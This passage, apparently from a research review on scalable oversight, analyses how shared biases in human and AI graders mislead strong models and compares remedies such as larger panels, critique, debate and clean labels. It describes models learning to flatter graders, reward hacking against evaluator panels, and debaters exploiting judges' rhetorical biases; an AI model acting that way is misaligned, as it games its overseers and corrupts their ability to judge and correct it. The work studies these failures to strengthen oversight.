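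This argument has some force because knowledge of how people usually go wrong adds information the labels lack. It could help a student tell an excellent grader with a slight weakness for style from a poor one who is easily impressed. The student could also look for easy cases that distinguish the two, such as a flattering answer with an obvious error, and ask the grader about them.

But recognising a mistake doesn't make a student correct it. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises every departure from the labels, even one that improves the answer. If flattery swayed the grader, a student that discounted it would fit the grader's choices less well, and training would push the student back towards them. Reinforcement learning might go further and teach the student to flatter, because the knowledge needed to discount flattery is also useful for producing it.

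The confidence loss gives the student's own judgement more weight, but whether this helps depends on the student's initial judgement. Suppose the student's target is 25% the biased grader's verdict and 75% its own. The grader approves correct but plain answers 15% of the time. If the student already approves such an answer, its average target is (0.25 × 15%) + 75% ≈ 79%, so it continues to approve, but if it rejects the answer, the target is only about 4%, so it continues to reject.

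The same method can therefore protect an accurate student from a biased grader or entrench the bias in a student that has already learned it. In Burns and colleagues' version, the weight on the student's own verdict starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, so the labels have the most influence early on. They got large improvements on most language tasks, which suggests that their students usually started closer to the truth than to the weak model's mistakes. These results don't establish whether a student would also start closer to the truth than to human mistakes.

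Techniques designed for random noise didn't solve the problem either. Burns and colleagues tried a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels and found no improvement over ordinary training. They also added random errors to the weak labels, which made the supervisor harder to imitate, especially early in training, but didn't make the students more accurate.

### The missing experiment with human graders

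None of these studies trains a strong language model on real people's verdicts and compares it with the same model trained on labels that are equally accurate but have random errors. Burns and colleagues came closest to proposing this comparison. They suggested having third graders supervise the strongest models, to check whether human labels gave results similar to those from a small model's labels, but left this for future work.

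The experiment would need answers with gold labels, including many that are correct but plain or wrong but persuasive. People would judge the answers without seeing the gold labels. Researchers would then randomly flip gold labels to create a second set of labels with the same false positive and false negative rates as the human verdicts. They would train identical models on the two sets, and a third on the unaltered gold labels. The third model would be used to measure how many of the graders' mistakes a model makes without being trained on their verdicts.

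Collecting 13,000 verdicts, as many labels as Burns and colleagues' students had in the SciQ test, looks feasible. At three minutes each, the time limit for Wen and colleagues' reading questions, the verdicts would take 650 hours. That is well under half of the roughly 1,700 hours that Recchia and colleagues' participants spent on research.

The most informative test would measure each student's accuracy on new answers where persuasiveness and correctness conflict. If the student trained on random errors did well on these answers and the student trained on human verdicts repeated the graders' mistakes, the difference would come from the pattern of the errors, since both sets of labels would be equally accurate. Larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes. Repeating the comparison with larger students would test whether they also copy fewer human mistakes or instead copy more.

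## Which remedies change the pattern of human error

A developer can mostly make up for random grading errors by collecting more labels, but errors that graders share can teach a strong student the wrong rule. A remedy that makes graders more accurate may therefore do little for the student if it removes only random errors.

### More graders

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of several graders. Suppose there are n of them, each grader's error has variance σ², and any two graders' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

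variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The last term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but ρσ² remains. If ρ is 0.2, ten graders reduce the variance to 28% of one grader's and a hundred reduce it to 20.8%, but no number of graders can reduce it below 20%.

A bias in the mean that all the graders share, such as overrating confident answers by two points, doesn't shrink at all.

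The same bias can appear as a correlation or as a shift in the mean, depending on which answers a researcher examines. The biased grader in the two-feature model misjudges 85% of conflicting answers and 5% of the others. Across all answers, the errors of two such graders have a correlation of 0.65, so any number of them is worth at most about 1.5 independent graders. Among conflicting answers alone, their errors are uncorrelated, but their majority vote will almost always be wrong.

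Disagreement between graders doesn't reveal the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that if graders' errors are equally large, the expected disagreement in a panel is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A developer who sends only disputed answers for review will therefore mostly find noise rather than shared errors. Selecting the panel's favourite answer then magnifies the errors that remain. If a model writes K answers, the amount by which the panel overrates its favourite can grow in proportion to √(log K) times the standard deviation of the panel's average error. Adding graders can reduce that standard deviation only to √ρ times a single grader's.

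Several recent studies have measured how much shared errors weaken panels, but they tested AI judges, not people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

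In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine verdicts contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority verdict was right on 72% of items, whereas that of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

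Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 91% to 93% of answer pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of the first three models (93.3%).

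Asking the same judge again helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from one model.

People's errors may be more independent than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels for the same items were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But the gold label was the majority view of 100 people, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as the truth. The estimate therefore can't include these shared errors, which do a student model the most harm.

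### Showing graders the case against an answer

Another kind of remedy changes what graders see. In critique, a model looks for flaws in an answer and shows them to the grader. This could reduce shared error, since graders who all miss the same flaw may recognise it once the model points it out. But a critic can also create a new shared error by making a plausible objection to a correct answer.

Simple aids have had mixed results. People approved fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, but research guidance made no detectable difference. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies check only whether a judge reached the right verdict, not whether they found the flaw. This matters because a grader who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason may not reject the next one.

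Debate gives each side an opponent who gains by exposing its mistakes. Under the two-feature model, this might work better than adding graders because it can remove the advantage that a biased grader gives the more persuasive answer. If both debaters are equally persuasive, only the grader's sensitivity to correctness is left to favor one side. The verdict may still be barely better than a guess, but its errors are now random, so more labels can overcome them. Debate fails to the extent that some false claims are easier to argue for than the truth.

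Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly assigned side. The consultant therefore argues for the wrong answer half the time, usually much more often than a real assistant would. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier work in which judges agreed more with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after.

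According to the study's session counts, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% of sessions where it was wrong. This comparison doesn't depend on how often the consultant was right. The table's figures for debate are based on the assumption that judges were equally accurate whether the claim was true or false.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
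| Correct answers approved | 84% | 70% |
| Wrong answers approved | 63% | 30% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 61% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time | 79% | 70% |

If these rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, consultancy would produce more accurate verdicts than debate overall, but judges would accept twice as many wrong answers. The overall advantage Rahman and colleagues found for debate therefore depends partly on how often their consultant was wrong. Debate's lower false positive rate is better evidence that it changes the pattern of error.

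In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, with the consultant assigned to each side equally often, changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%.

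They also tested whether groups did better. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% afterwards. Individuals in much the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Discussing the debate with other participants didn't help either, as accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. These figures fit the theory well, because new arguments can correct a false belief that most of the group holds, but a vote can't.

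Debate doesn't help every judge. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. A developer who trains a reward model or an AI judge to stand in for people can't assume that debate will help it as it helps them. Carro and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, with debate helping most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

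Persuasive style still sways judges in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, one debater used a rhetorical trick, such as professional jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks shifted verdicts towards that debater by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the accused was guilty or innocent. No single trick had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only debates where the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average trick may have a smaller effect than this.

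Only one side used a trick in each of these debates. Training would presumably teach both sides to use tricks, and their effects might then largely cancel out. The study did not test this, and the cancelling would depend on the tricks working equally well for true and false claims.

### Debate that tolerates some wrong answers

A debate could also leave people's errors in place and avoid depending on them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers large questions that break down into many smaller ones, some of which a person must answer. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions in some distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving then adds a rule in two parts:

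- Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than a share ε of the distribution.
- If the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob can replace the person's answer with any other answer.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of questions and ε is also 1%. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can choose the questions people get wrong and correct any answers that help Alice. But Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the claim survives any such set of errors. Unlike averaging, this method can tolerate errors that all point the same way, provided there aren't too many of them.

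Bob's set could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to reject each question as it comes up. Sampling questions from the distribution would show whether the copy rejects too many. But the copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

The choice of question distribution is a more basic problem. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. This is the same danger as adversarially correlated error in RLHF. Developers could measure errors on the questions that debates produce, but people might get far more than 1% of those wrong.

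Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many questions have no known answer to compare with a person's. Irving replied that in some cases a team with more expertise and time could answer a sample of questions more accurately, which would give some idea of the error rate if the distribution were known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving acknowledged that this second method would set ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe. It also wouldn't measure how much error people make.

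Wei Dai also doubted that many claims could survive Bob's replacements. The answers relevant to one narrow question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could replace every one of them without reaching the limit. Suppose ε is 1%, there are a million equally common questions, and a claim depends on 50 of them. Bob can replace 10,000 answers, including all 50 that matter, so Alice will lose even if the claim is true and people answered those 50 questions correctly. Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε.

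Other formal guarantees need a similar limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person checking a single model's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and anyone applying them has to supply that rate for their own case.

### A few reliable labels

In the two-feature model, one clean label on an answer where correctness and persuasiveness conflict would show which one a student should follow. Real graders could be biased in more than one way, so developers would need more clean labels.

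Li and Cai calculate how many clean labels a developer needs to choose the best mixture of several weak supervisors. With m supervisors and n randomly chosen clean labels, the expected extra squared error from choosing an imperfect mixture is at most

v² × (m − 1) / n

where v² is an upper limit on the average squared value of the clean labels. If the labels are +1 and −1, v² is 1, so five supervisors and 100 clean labels give an extra error of at most 0.04. The number of features in the student doesn't matter, because the weak labels do most of the teaching and the clean ones only decide how much weight each supervisor gets.

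This result, like Li and Cai's others, covers only students that learn linearly. Choosing a better mixture also can't remove an error that every supervisor shares, because the weights add up to one and so every mixture contains the shared error in full. Clean labels can still show whether a student trained on a mixture is likely to do better or worse than the mixture itself.

Random sampling may miss the cases that matter most. If a kind of answer makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 clean labels has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Training could later make that kind of answer common. Developers can reduce the risk by seeking clean labels for persuasive but doubtful answers, and by collecting new labels as the model changes.

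Clean labels must also be free of the bias they are used to detect. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a measure of quality looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, so an unreliable expert can make a panel appear more biased than it is. Using two measures with independent errors avoids this problem. An automatic test and an expert are more likely to meet this condition than two experts with the same training.

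### Learning where weak labels fail

A clean sample can also help developers decide which weak labels to keep. *Trust Functions* uses questions with known answers to train a small neural network that estimates, from a weak model's internal activity, whether the model's answer is right. The network then scores the weak model's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

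On several sets of general-knowledge questions, a weak model was right 43.1% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 80.9% after training on the selected ones. Training on gold labels gave 81.2%. The network still worked on new question sets in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

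This remedy can address systematic errors because it learns where the supervisor tends to be wrong. But it relies on the supervisor's internal activity, which developers can't read in a person. A version for human graders would need other clues, such as how long they took, how confident they said they were, and how they judged similar answers. The paper notes that stated confidence and similar signals often make confident mistakes look more reliable than they are.

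Selection can also discard the most informative answers. If most of the selected questions are easy ones where the correct answer is also the persuasive one, their labels will be accurate, but a student won't learn from them whether to follow correctness or persuasiveness.

Developers can estimate how likely it is that graders agree because of a shared bias, rather than discard labels. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, jointly estimate how likely a label is to be right and how likely it is that a bias is leading several judges to support it. Their system uses these estimates to decide whether to accept a label, ask another judge to check it, refer it for a final decision or obtain a new one.

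Suppose a label has a 75% chance of being right, a 15% chance of being wrong for an ordinary reason, and a 10% chance of being wrong because of a bias that later graders share. Those graders confirm 90% of right labels, 20% of ordinary mistakes and 90% of mistakes caused by the bias, so they confirm 48% of wrong labels overall. After five confirmations, a developer who treated each as independent evidence would be 98.6% confident in the label. A developer who accounted for the shared bias would be 88% confident, and more confirmations from similar graders would hardly change that. A new label can help if it comes from a source that the bias affects differently.

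The measured benefits are modest. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the two possibilities together reduced the combined cost of checking and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. In a test on factual claims with real AI systems, the reduction was 2.67%. The method also depends on knowing how often each bias occurs and how strongly it affects each kind of judge, which in practice would require clean labels.

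Allowing for shared errors may not change the choice of method. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples from each of eight factuality datasets to choose between a simple majority vote and rules designed for shared errors, and they chose the majority vote every time.

### Where clean labels could come from

For some tasks, developers can get clean labels by giving experts more time. This is expensive, and experts don't always produce a usable verdict. In *FindTheFlaws*, experts marked only 222 of 319 medical items as reliable enough to use. *FindTheFlaws* also includes flawed solutions written by experts, or written by models and checked by people. A developer who plants an error in a verified answer knows the result is wrong without grading it. However, planted errors may be easier to find than those that survive training on human approval.

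Other clean labels come from outcomes, such as whether a program passes thorough tests, a proof passes a computer check, or a prediction comes true. These sources don't cover questions that no person can grade and no test can settle in time to be useful. For those questions, developers would have to learn how graders fail on questions with known answers and assume that they fail in the same way.

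Results from AI systems give some support to this assumption. *Trust Functions* trained its network on one set of maths problems and used it on a harder set, where it helped students recover about 90% of the improvement they would have gained from gold labels. But the harder problems had known answers, so the researchers could check that the method worked.

Based on Yue and Vance's results with an AI judge, the assumption is probably safer for preferences about style than for gaps in knowledge. If people are similar, developers could measure how much confident wording sways graders on solved problems and correct for it on unsolved ones. They would have no comparable way to learn which false claims about an unsolved problem the graders would believe.
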